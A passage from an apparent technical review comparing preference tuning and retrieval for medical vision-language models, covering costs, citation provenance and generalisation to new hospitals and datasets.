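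Song and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that preference tuning can improve a model's visual perception. They are somewhat surprising because both answers in each preference pair concerned the same image. In P²-DPO, Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs made by correcting text give only a weak training signal to the visual parts of a model, and that pairs which differ in how much visual information they contain give a stronger one. Song and colleagues' results suggest that even the weaker signal can be useful when the encoder is free to change. The improvement may not carry over to medicine, where a decisive finding can be far fainter than the objects in a photograph.

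MedAlign uses guidance from a better encoder instead of preference pairs. *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (Chang, Wang and Ma, 2026) examined 100 abdominal CT scans and found that LLaVA-Med's internal vectors for liver cancer were mixed up with those for healthy liver and nearby organs. UniMed-CLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and text, separated them better. Simply replacing the original encoder's output with UniMed-CLIP's made answers worse, probably because the language model had not learned to use the new output.

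MedAlign instead trains the language model to imitate two patterns from UniMed-CLIP. One is how similar each patch of the image is to every other patch. If S_ij is the similarity of patches i and j in UniMed-CLIP, S′_ij is their similarity inside the language model, and there are N patches, training reduces

L_vis = (1 / N²) × Σ (S_ij − S′_ij)²

so that two patches of liver, for instance, get similar vectors. The other pattern is how UniMed-CLIP distributes its attention over the image. Training adds both losses to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, at one of the language model's middle layers.

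Chang and colleagues compared MedAlign with baselines that included the same models with supervised fine-tuning alone, but they did not compare it with DPO. On open questions, MedAlign raised LLaVA-Med's recall from 83.3 to 84.9 per cent on SLAKE and from 37.0 to 39.6 per cent on VQA-RAD. With HuatuoGPT-Vision, the CheXbert score on MIMIC-CXR reports rose from 27.6 to 29.5. These gains are small but consistent, and both of MedAlign's losses contributed to them. Better use of the image is a plausible cause, since the added training signal describes the image and not the wording of answers. But the model still depends on its original encoder when it answers, so MedAlign can only reorganise the information that encoder captures.

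### Retrieving similar images

V-RAG, from Chu and colleagues, addresses the objection that retrieval comes too late, since the model need not name a finding before the search begins. Like RULE, it searches with the image itself, but it gives the model the five most similar images as well as their reports, so the model can compare the woman's X-ray with others that radiologists have already read.

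Chu and colleagues tested it with RadFM on yes-or-no questions about diseases in MIMIC-CXR images.

| Version of RadFM | "Yes" answers that were correct (%) | Diseases present that it found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 92.1 | 20.6 |
| Retrieved reports only | 76.0 | 94.3 |
| V-RAG, images and reports | 77.0 | 92.0 |
| V-RAG with extra training | 79.0 | 92.1 |

V-RAG made RadFM miss far fewer diseases but also make many more false claims. By these figures, RadFM alone found about 21 of every 100 diseases present and falsely claimed about 2 others. With V-RAG, it found 92 and falsely claimed about 27.

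Retrieving images as well as reports seems to have helped little. The published F1 is 0.721 for V-RAG and 0.711 for reports alone, but an F1 calculated from the figures in the table is about 0.84 for both, with reports alone very slightly ahead. Retrieving images without their reports raised the published F1 from 0.381 to 0.705. Without reports, the images have no disease labels, so much of this gain may come from the model answering "yes" more often.

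The results were better for LLaVA, a general-purpose model that Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned on single X-rays. After further training on sets of several images, and with three similar cases retrieved for each question, the model found 94 per cent of the diseases, up from 48. The share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell only from 95 to 90 per cent. But the further training apparently included yes-or-no questions like those in the test, and Chu and colleagues did not test this model with retrieved reports alone.

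V-RAG can also correct a report after it has been drafted. RadFM answers a question about each disease mentioned in the draft or in the reports of similar patients, and a text-only language model rewrites the draft to match the answers. This raised the simplest version of RadGraph-F1 from 0.163 to 0.194. Chu and colleagues did not test the rewriting with answers RadFM gave without retrieval, so the improvement may come partly from asking about one disease at a time.

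## What retrieval costs and when it adds knowledge the model lacks

The second disputed point is whether retrieval is worth the extra computation. Preference tuning is done once per version of a model, but retrieval requires a search and a longer prompt for every question. This is worthwhile only if the search often supplies information the model lacks. The warning about levofloxacin in myasthenia gravis has been public for years, so a strong model may produce it without retrieval. Most of the evidence on this point comes from text-only systems.

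### General-purpose models against clinical retrieval tools

In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial retrieval tools for doctors. The study used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 questions from HealthBench, which grades written answers against doctors' criteria. The scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

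| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 real queries from doctors without knowing which system had written them. The general-purpose models again did better than the two clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summary in Google Search.

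Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the companies objected strongly. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused the researchers access to its system for a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their relevant interests. OpenEvidence also argued that general-purpose models may have trained on the benchmark answers. Peer reviewers had raised the same problem, so the team had added the real queries. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the results because the team had published only a sample of those queries. Two outside researchers found the real queries the most convincing part of the study, though one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, noted that such ratings favour fluent, conversational models.

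The HealthBench scores also look too high, because the published 88 almost certainly comes from an easier subset called Consensus. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 90.9 on Consensus but 46.5 on the full benchmark, where even the benchmark's own ideal answers scored only about 47. Using the subset changes what the score means, but not necessarily the ranking.

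A second study reached the opposite result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had 149 doctors compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21 points. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although the researchers have no affiliation with the company, and only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. Its lead was smaller among doctors without an OpenEvidence account.

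The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. The questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a hospital's ChatGPT system and those in the second study came from OpenEvidence, so each kind of system did best on questions its own users had asked. Results also depended on the questions in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), where OpenEvidence ranked first of ten systems on real-world cases and seventh on standardised ones.

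Neither comparison isolates the effect of retrieval. The makers of the clinical tools do not disclose their base models, so a tool could score lower because of a weak model or higher because of good formatting. Feng and colleagues also gave all the general-purpose models web search, so every system in their study could retrieve. Measuring what retrieval adds requires testing the same model with and without it.

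### Known facts and invented facts

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did this with four OpenAI models and the public graph PrimeKG. Their simple method found the entities most similar to the question and added the triples one step away from them. In the agent method, GPT-4.1 picked out the entities and wrote a database query, which it could correct up to twice if the query failed or returned nothing. The table shows accuracy on MedQA.

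| Model | No graph (%) | Simple search (%) | Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

The graph changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points. With only 150 to 200 questions, the margins of error were 4 to 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm. A pilot with eight questions had suggested that the graph helped weak models a lot and hurt strong ones, but that pattern disappeared in the larger test.

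The researchers then built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases, which no model could have learned about in training. On 150 questions with four options, the models scored 21 to 23 per cent without the graph, about the same as guessing, and 99 to 100 per cent with the agent method.

A third test mixed 24 well-known treatments with 80 invented facts in one graph. The agent raised accuracy on the invented facts from between 22 and 33 per cent to 100 per cent. Every model scored 100 per cent on the known facts with or without the graph, so the test could not show any gain from retrieval on those facts.

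Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when the model lacks the decisive fact. The results on invented facts support this well, but some of the failure on MedQA may come from poor searches. The agent's queries returned something for 82 per cent of questions, which the paper describes as success, but a query can return triples that do not help with the question.

The experiments also show that the fact doesn't need to come from a graph. In another test, 40 invented facts appeared only in written documents, and the models answered 80 questions about them. Accuracy was 20 per cent without the documents and 100 per cent with either the relevant passage in the prompt or a graph of facts that a model had extracted from the documents. The text method was given the passage and did not have to search for it.

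The graph halved the number of model calls. The text method used one call for each of the 80 questions. The graph method used 40 calls to extract the facts, and a simple program then answered the other 40 questions by looking up the stored facts. The saving depends on how often each fact comes up. If each came up only once, there would be no saving, and if each came up ten times, the graph method would need a tenth as many calls as the text method. The program can answer only questions in a form its developers anticipated.

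Mandarapu and Kunkunuru develop the graph database they tested, so they have an interest in showing that graphs are useful. This makes their negative result on PrimeKG more credible, but it is also a reason for some caution about their advice to use graphs for private hospital data. They did not test a real hospital's graph, and none of their questions involved an image.

### Thirteen new drugs

The most realistic test used 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. Given a condition and a list of recent drugs, the models chose the correct drug about 84 per cent of the time without retrieval.

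Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute this to the drugs' names, whose endings often indicate the type of drug. For example, "-penem" marks a group of antibiotics, so a model can match an unfamiliar drug with that ending to a urinary infection. Pivekimab sunirine, for a rare blood cancer, was the only drug the models nearly always missed. They got it right in 1 of 12 attempts, but the graph supplied the correct answer.

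Drug names probably do not explain all of the models' correct answers. The models chose tividenofusp alfa for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, 83 per cent of the time, although its name gives little indication of its use. New drugs spend years in trials before approval, so the training data may have included information about some of them. Either way, a recent approval date does not prove that a model needs retrieval to answer questions about a drug.

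Guessing a drug's main use is also easier than knowing whether it is safe for a particular patient. The ending of a new drug's name may suggest that it treats pneumonia, but a doctor treating someone with myasthenia gravis also needs to know about exceptions and warnings, which the 13-drug test did not cover.

### Evidence that models fail to use

Retrieval can also fail when the model lacks the answer. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten medical datasets, with four search methods and four text collections. On open-ended questions, retrieval raised the average word-overlap score by at most 1.2 points. On multiple-choice questions, it often made the smaller models worse. Mistral-7B, for instance, scored 75.7 per cent without retrieval and between 68.6 and 72.3 per cent with it.

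The researchers then selected 100 research questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information. Without the retrieved texts, the models answered 38 to 46 per cent of these correctly. With texts from a keyword search, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 41 to 66 per cent. Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, did not improve with any search method, and this cannot be because it already knew the answers, since it got more than half of them wrong without retrieval.

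Irrelevant text did even more harm. Adding 20 unrelated documents cut Llama's score from 66 to 26 per cent, well below its score with no retrieval. The near-perfect results on invented facts therefore show how well retrieval can work under good conditions, when one lookup answers the question and the model has not learned a conflicting answer.

Results also vary with the model and the search. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that searching textbooks did improve MedQA scores, and that medically trained models used the retrieved text better than general-purpose ones. HeteroRAG's graph improved a vision-language model trained to use retrieved text by 3.7 points. That training may explain why it gained when others did not.

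### Narrow and merged graphs

A larger graph is more likely to contain the necessary fact, but it can also return more irrelevant facts. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) built three graphs from PubMed abstracts, one on type 2 diabetes, one on Alzheimer's disease, and one on the two diseases together. They tested seven models on 100 questions based on the joint graph and 110 based on facts common to the other two. The table gives three models' accuracy on the joint-graph questions.

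| Model | No graph (%) | Diabetes (%) | Alzheimer's (%) | Joint (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79 | 83 | 88 | 84 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 69 | 66 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 | 86 | 91 | 92 | 92 |

The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that matching the graph's scope to the question is decisive. The Alzheimer's graph raised Mixtral's accuracy by 9 points on the first question set and 10 on the second. But the joint graph lowered accuracy for five of the seven models on the first set, even though it matched that set exactly because the researchers had written the questions from it. The Alzheimer's graph was the only one with a positive average effect, a negligible 0.006 on the F1 scale from 0 to 1.

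The evidence that merged graphs distract models is somewhat stronger. On the second set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61 per cent with no graph, 56 with the Alzheimer's graph and 48 with all three. But Mixtral did about equally well with the Alzheimer's graph and the merged one, so merging does not harm every model.

Anuyah and colleagues also tested two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on the same questions without a graph. They answered 99 and 98 per cent of the first set correctly, which leaves almost no room for retrieval to improve the results. They scored only 63 and 70 per cent on the second set, so strong models may still need help with more specialised facts.

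### Mixing retrieved and internalised knowledge

If models already know much of what a search returns, they could write some of the background themselves. MedRGAG (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *From Retrieval to Generation*) combines retrieved and generated text. It first fetches five passages from textbooks and Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini summarises the useful part of each passage and names three facts that are still missing. Llama-3.1-8B writes a short document on each missing fact and two more on the question in general. GPT-4o mini then chooses the best five of the ten documents for the answering model to read.

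| Version, with Qwen2.5-7B answering | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | MMLU, medical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 62.4 | 55.5 | 75.8 |
| MedRGAG, complete | 75.6 | 62.1 | 81.6 |
| without the written documents | 63.5 | 58.7 | 78.0 |
| without retrieval | 72.9 | 61.2 | 80.4 |

Removing the model-written documents lowered scores by 3.4 to 12.1 points, compared with only 1.0 to 2.7 for removing retrieval, so the knowledge in the models' weights was more useful for exam questions than the retrieved passages.

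However, much of that knowledge came from the helper models, not the one answering the question. In the PrimeKG experiment, GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.7 per cent on MedQA, higher than the whole MedRGAG system, although the samples differed. Asking the helper directly might have been more accurate, and it would take one model call per question instead of about 13. The model-written documents also have no source that a doctor could check.

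### What each question costs

Retrieval adds entity linking, a search and a longer prompt to every question, and some systems also generate several candidate answers. The search usually takes little time. *E^2GraphRAG* (2025) identifies entity extraction as its main overhead and describes graph search time as negligible compared with language-model calls. In HalluciGuard-Eye, the lookup took about a tenth of the time needed for a report.

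Prompt length varies enormously between graph systems. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) measured these averages on medical questions:

| Method | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text retrieval | 954 |
| HippoRAG2 | 1,020 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 4,298 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 39,821 |
| LightRAG | 100,310 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 332,881 |

Global search uses so much compute because it runs a language model over summaries of the whole graph. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports about 196 model calls and 2.34 million tokens per question for the same method. That is seven times the token count in the table, so token use evidently depends heavily on the settings. Each question took 42.8 seconds, compared with 2.7 for Fast-GraphRAG. The longer wait would hardly be practical for a radiologist reading a long list of X-rays.

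Using more tokens to build the graph can reduce the number needed to answer questions. *AtomicRAG* (2026) used 0.70 million more tokens than HippoRAG2 to build its graph for a medical benchmark, but 1.66 million fewer to answer the questions. Token counts don't include the experts' work in checking triples.

Nearly all the work in preference tuning happens before the model answers its first question, and it recurs whenever guidance changes. MMedPO's training took only a few hours, so preparing the preference pairs and testing the new version probably took more work than the training itself. The same pattern applies to models such as CheXPO-v2, which use graph-style rewards only in training.

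### A break-even example

If T is the full cost of preparing a tuned model and c is the extra cost of retrieval per question, the two methods cost the same after

N = T / c

questions. Suppose that pairs, training and testing cost $6,000, and that retrieval adds 5,000 tokens per question at $2 per million tokens, or $0.01. These prices are invented. Break-even comes at 600,000 questions, which a hospital group asking 1,000 questions a day would reach in about 20 months.

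The break-even point depends heavily on the graph method. Microsoft's global search uses 332,881 tokens per question, which would cost about $0.67 at the same token price, so break-even would come after 9,000 questions. With HippoRAG2, which uses 1,020 tokens per question, it would come after about 2.9 million.

Changes in medical guidance favour retrieval. If the developers have to retune the model r times a year and maintaining the graph costs U a year, the annual costs are equal at

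N = (r × T − U) / c

questions a year. With U at $5,000, break-even is 100,000 questions a year for one round of tuning and 700,000 for two. The hospital group asks 365,000, so retrieval would cost it $8,650 a year. That is more than one round of tuning ($6,000) but less than two ($12,000).

This calculation assumes that the two methods do the same job, although they mostly address different errors. For retrieval alone, a more useful figure is the cost of each additional correct answer:

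cost per additional correct answer = c / (g − h)

Here g is the share of all answers that retrieval changes from wrong to right, and h is the share it changes from right to wrong. If g is 3 per cent and h is 1 per cent, each additional correct answer costs $0.50, which is cheap if it prevents a dangerous prescription. But if h is as large as g, retrieval does not improve accuracy. For GPT-4o mini with the simple PrimeKG search, h was 3.4 percentage points larger than g.

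### Retrieving only when necessary

A system could search only when the model is likely to lack the answer, which would reduce the overhead and harm of retrieval. Hu and colleagues mention existing methods in which a model assesses whether it needs retrieval and whether the retrieved text is relevant. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not test such methods and describe when retrieval is necessary as an open question.

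Searching only when the model seems to lack a fact could avoid most searches and keep most of the gain in accuracy. Suppose that 5 per cent of questions depend on a fact the model lacks, and retrieval raises accuracy on those by 77 points, about the gain on the invented facts, with no effect on the rest. Searching for every question would raise average accuracy by about 3.9 points. A filter that catches 80 per cent of the questions that need a search, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, would keep 3.1 of those points while searching for only 13.5 per cent of questions.

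The filter is hard to build because the obvious signal, the model's own confidence, can be high even when the model is wrong, as the invented findings in *HalluCXR* showed. If a model has never learned of a warning about levofloxacin, that gap may not lower its confidence when it recommends the drug. Confidence may work better for questions where the model is uncertain between known alternatives than for those that depend on facts it never learned.

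Fixed rules avoid this problem for some questions. A system could always search when a question involves a prescription, a recently approved drug or a local protocol, and answer from the image alone when asked which lobe contains an opacity. Some doctors already work this way. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on difficult cases. With rules like these, the system would run a search for the levofloxacin question, but it would also run some unnecessary searches.

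### Sources and quick corrections

Retrieval can be worth using even when it leaves accuracy unchanged, because it gives doctors sources to check. Models are poor at citing sources from memory. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36 scenarios about neuromuscular diseases, including myasthenia gravis. Even when the models were told to cite PubMed papers, at most 15.3 per cent of a model's citations were relevant. Most of the others were real papers on unrelated subjects, so a doctor who checked only that the paper existed would be misled.

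The team then gave GPT-4.1 facts from a graph in which every relation carried a PubMed identifier. All 203 papers it cited were real and on the right subject, which made its answers easier to check. The answers covered 72 per cent of the expected clinical features, compared with 74 per cent without retrieval, a difference well within the margin of error.

Individual claims were less well supported than the paper's abstract suggests. The paper's abstract reports 99 per cent "claim-support agreement" in an audit of 200 claims, but that figure counts every claim that the cited abstract did not contradict. Another language model rated only 53 per cent as directly supported by the cited abstract. Most of the rest were on the right topic but went beyond what the cited abstract stated. Only 37 per cent of all claims in the answers had a citation.

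The paper also argues that traceable answers require a graph, because GPT-4.1 produced no verifiable citations when it received similar material as plain text. But the plain text came without PubMed identifiers, so the model had none to copy. Plain-text passages with identifiers might have made answers as traceable as the graph did.

*MAM-AI* (2026) makes a similar case for retrieval in an on-device system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Retrieval slightly lowered average answer quality, but the developers kept it because staff can check each claim against a guideline passage. Retrieval also matters a great deal for the occasional question about a local protocol or dose that was not in the model's training data.

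A graph is also quicker to correct than a tuned model, but a false triple takes effect as quickly as a correction. When Ahmed and colleagues tested their system with deliberately false facts, it resisted 80 per cent of them and the rest influenced its answers. The system's records made it possible to trace each of these to its source, whereas a false fact learned through preference tuning leaves no such record.

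## Whether preference-tuned models stay accurate on unfamiliar data

Developers usually test preference-tuned medical models on questions from the same datasets that supplied the training pairs, as the FIRE-MPO team did. Images and questions in everyday use will differ from those data. The third disputed point is whether the gains persist despite that difference.

### Five ways the data can change

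Suppose a model learned from preference pairs about chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, and a doctor elsewhere uses it for a woman with myasthenia gravis. The mildest change is a new dataset of similar X-rays with different rules for what counts as a finding. Images from a new hospital or scanner may also be darker or show less severely ill patients. The image type changes if she has a CT scan instead, and the question form changes if her doctor asks "Where is the opacity?" when every training question had a yes-or-no answer. Medical facts can change too, for example when regulators add a warning about her antibiotic.

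A model may stay accurate on one kind of unfamiliar data and fail on another. HeteroRAG was tested on new datasets. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2026) also used new datasets in *GRASP*, but some of the eight image types they tested were also in the training data. Hein and colleagues tested CheXalign at a second hospital and on six other tasks, and Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, used X-rays from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, tested new topics and a new question form, but only in text. None of these studies tested a preference-tuned medical model on facts that changed after its training.

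### Why gains might carry over, and why they might not

The optimistic argument is that preference tuning changes a model's general behavior. If the preference pairs teach a model to check the image before stating which side a finding is on, that should help at any hospital.

One reason to expect preference-tuned models to lose accuracy on unfamiliar data is that the DPO loss, including its comparison with the reference model, is computed only on the training pairs. It therefore doesn't directly control how the model answers questions about other images. If 80 per cent of the opacities in the training data are on the right, for example, a model can lower its loss by answering "right" regardless of the image. It would then be correct 80 per cent of the time at the hospital that supplied the data, where a test might not reveal the problem, but only 50 per cent of the time at a hospital where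 both sides are equally common.

### HeteroRAG's three unfamiliar test sets

Chen and colleagues tested HeteroRAG on three datasets for which they had no training questions. OMVQA-Rad has 1,200 questions about radiology images, and OMVQA-Oph has 1,200 about eye images, both from the OmniMedVQA collection. Quilt-VQA has 343 questions about pathology images from teaching videos. Every system in the table starts from Lingshu-7B, whose original training may have included similar images. DoLa is a decoding method that compares the predictions of the model's earlier and later layers and requires no training.

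| System | Further training | Retrieves | OMVQA-Rad (%) | OMVQA-Oph (%) | Quilt-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | none | nothing | 74.92 | 80.83 | 49.27 |
| with DoLa | none | nothing | 73.67 | 80.17 | 66.76 |
| Fine-tuned | supervised | nothing | 75.00 | 82.17 | 63.85 |
| FactMM-RAG | supervised | reports | 75.58 | 81.50 | 69.68 |
| RULE | preference | reports | 74.67 | 79.50 | 60.35 |
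| MMed-RAG | preference | reports | 76.33 | 79.08 | 67.35 |
| MIRA | supervised | reports, documents | 76.58 | 82.50 | 68.80 |
| HeteroRAG | preference | reports, documents | 80.42 | 86.00 | 72.89 |
| HeteroRAG, retrieval off | preference | nothing | 74.33 | 80.58 | 49.85 |

HeteroRAG answered over 60 more questions correctly than the untuned model on each OMVQA set, too many to be chance. The two earlier preference-tuned systems did much worse. On OMVQA-Oph, RULE got 16 fewer questions right than the untuned model and MMed-RAG got 21 fewer. Those differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the tuning helped with new eye images. FactMM-RAG, which learned to use the same reports through supervised fine-tuning, averaged 75.6 per cent across the three sets, compared with 74.3 for MMed-RAG and 71.5 for RULE.

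Most of these systems retrieved material during the test, so their scores do not isolate the effect of tuning. The last row comes closer because it shows HeteroRAG without retrieval. Its average matched the untuned model's, as the ablations showed, and no individual score differs by more than 0.6 points, so the average does not hide a larger drop.

Much of HeteroRAG's advantage over MIRA on unfamiliar data seems to come from better searches by its trained query generator. When Chen and colleagues replaced the generator with a simpler search, HeteroRAG's average fell to 75.4 per cent, slightly below MIRA's 76.0. HeteroRAG's lead therefore doesn't clearly favour preference tuning over supervised fine-tuning, even though both systems had access to the same material.

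The gain on Quilt-VQA needs even more caution. DoLa, which adds no medical knowledge, raised the untuned model's score there by 17 points. That result is unstable, because an earlier version of the paper gives DoLa only 50.44 per cent on the same test. A stronger reason for caution is that LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision both scored exactly 66.18 per cent before tuning, although LLaVA-Med was far weaker on the OMVQA sets. Perhaps both models gave the same answer to nearly every question, and that answer is correct about two thirds of the time. If so, Lingshu-7B could have gained a lot just by changing how often it answered "yes".

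HeteroRAG improved those two models by only 2.9 and 4.4 points on Quilt-VQA, compared with 23.6 for Lingshu-7B, which supports this suspicion. On OMVQA-Rad, all three models improved by similar amounts (4.8 to 6.0 points), which is better evidence that the complete system works on new data.

### What changed without training questions from the same source

In the earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also trained on 4,200 questions from each OMVQA collection, so the data in those two tests was familiar. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much each method relied on that training. The table shows accuracy on OMVQA-Oph. MKGF retrieves documents and MedDr retrieves reports, both without further training.

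| System | With training questions from OMVQA (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B, untuned | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| with MKGF | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| with MedDr | 83.8 | 79.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no retrieval | 87.2 | 82.2 |
| RULE | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| MMed-RAG | 88.2 | 79.1 |
| HeteroRAG | 91.3 | 86.0 |

The accuracy gain from supervised fine-tuning fell from 6.3 points with familiar questions to 1.3 points without them. HeteroRAG's gain fell from 10.4 points to about half that, while MMed-RAG went from 7.3 points above the untuned model to 1.8 points below it.

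MedDr's row complicates this comparison because it also lost more than four points, despite involving no training on these questions. The retrieved reports must therefore have become less useful between the two versions, possibly because the later version used image matching to remove reports that overlapped with the test sets. The same change could account for all of RULE's loss and about half of MMed-RAG's. Other settings changed too, including the length of HeteroRAG's preference tuning. The figures suggest that both kinds of tuning lose much of their benefit on a new dataset, but they cannot show which loses more.

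### From one hospital to another

CheXalign provides the most direct test of DPO at a new hospital. Hein and colleagues built their preference pairs only from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from an emergency department. They also tested the tuned models on CheXpert Plus, whose X-rays come from inpatient and outpatient centres.

The table shows the percentage change in GREEN scores after tuning. The length-controlled version penalises reports longer than the radiologist's. IPO and KTO are two of the alternatives to DPO that Hein and colleagues tried on CheXagent.

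| Model and loss | Score used to build pairs | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, CheXpert Plus | Length-controlled, MIMIC-CXR | Length-controlled, CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, DPO | GREEN | +30.6 | +29.9 | +20.5 | +9.7 |
| CheXagent, DPO | BERTScore | +14.4 | +12.0 | +11.0 | +2.8 |
| CheXagent, IPO | GREEN | +30.9 | +34.6 | +29.3 | +31.9 |
| CheXagent, KTO | GREEN | +31.9 | +37.2 | +34.1 | +31.4 |
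| CheXagent, KTO | BERTScore | +21.9 | +24.0 | +28.2 | +23.1 |
| CheXagent-2, DPO | GREEN | +18.9 | +10.9 | +14.1 | +5.3 |
| CheXagent-2, DPO | BERTScore | +8.1 | +2.9 | +9.6 | +1.8 |

Every tuned version still beat the original model at the second hospital, but with DPO the length-controlled gain fell by more than half in all four cases. After DPO, CheXagent's reports were apparently too long for the second hospital, which suggests that the model had learned something about length that did not transfer. IPO and KTO kept most or all of their gains, so the problem may be DPO's loss function rather than preference tuning in general.

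The second hospital's data may not have been very unfamiliar to the models. Before tuning, CheXagent had almost the same GREEN score on both datasets, and CheXagent-2 scored slightly higher on CheXpert Plus. Hein and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported CheXbert scores, their more independent measure, only for MIMIC-CXR. They also did not test extra supervised fine-tuning of the original models on the same reports, so the experiment cannot show whether its effects would have carried over to the second hospital equally well.

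The other six tasks test how the model handles a different form of question. CheXagent-2's average across them stayed the same after tuning on GREEN with DPO, because small gains in classifying images (83.0 to 84.8 per cent) and identifying single diseases (65.5 to 66.7) offset losses in question answering and reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that a version of DPO could improve captions while making reports less complete, even on familiar data.

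### Reinforcement learning at other hospitals

Several newer studies use reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which assign each answer a reward. They do not test DPO, but the models they train could fail on new data for similar reasons.

Berger and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, to list the diseases visible in a chest X-ray. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 MIMIC-CXR images, paired with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 wrote after being given the correct labels. They then applied GRPO to 1,000 more images, with a reward based on how closely the model's list matched the labels. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each disease.

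GRPO raised macro-F1 by 23 per cent, to 0.346, on 518 examples from Stanford's CheXpert dataset, but lowered it by 19 per cent on 488 examples from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Supervised fine-tuning had improved the NIH result. Berger and colleagues note a similar pattern in NV-Reason-CXR-3B, an Nvidia model trained on 50 times as much data, and conclude that careful supervised fine-tuning may be safer for clinical use.

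The abstract calls the CheXpert result "in-distribution", but the training images came from MIMIC-CXR, and the methods section describes both test sets as out-of-distribution. GRPO therefore improved results on images from one new hospital and worsened them on images from another. The labels may explain the difference, because the training data used CheXpert's disease labels, while the NIH labels came from a different program. A model rewarded for matching labels can learn the labeling patterns of the program that produced them, which would help on CheXpert but not on the NIH images. With fewer than 500 examples, rare diseases could also shift the average considerably.

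Two studies of report writing reached more favourable conclusions. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that supervised fine-tuning overfits to stock phrases. They report that optimising directly for the evaluation measures gave gains that held across institutions and the best overall result on the ReXrank leaderboard. However, a model trained on the evaluation measures has an advantage when the same measures are used to score it elsewhere.

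*EditGRPO* also reports that models generalise better to other report collections with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning alone. But reinforcement learning needed supervised fine-tuning as a starting point. On MIMIC-CXR, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 0.44 across the report measures after supervised fine-tuning and 0.17 after GRPO alone.

### Supervised fine-tuning can learn the wrong habit

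*GRASP* compares supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under equal conditions. Dong and colleagues trained the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B on 12,893 questions with answers of one to three words, mostly from PathVQA, SLAKE, VQA-RAD and the GMAI-MMBench benchmark. They tested it on 11,575 questions from OmniMedVQA, the source of HeteroRAG's two OMVQA sets. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

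| Training | SLAKE, familiar (%) | New dataset, open (%) | New dataset, yes or no (%) | New dataset, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.9 | 63.6 | 25.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.3 | 22.9 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| GSPO | 59.8 | 22.8 | 60.8 | 28.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning was much better on SLAKE but made the model worse overall on the new dataset. The two methods did equally well on the new open questions, so the overall difference came entirely from the yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to 93 per cent of these was "no", so the table gives balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on the "yes" and "no" questions.

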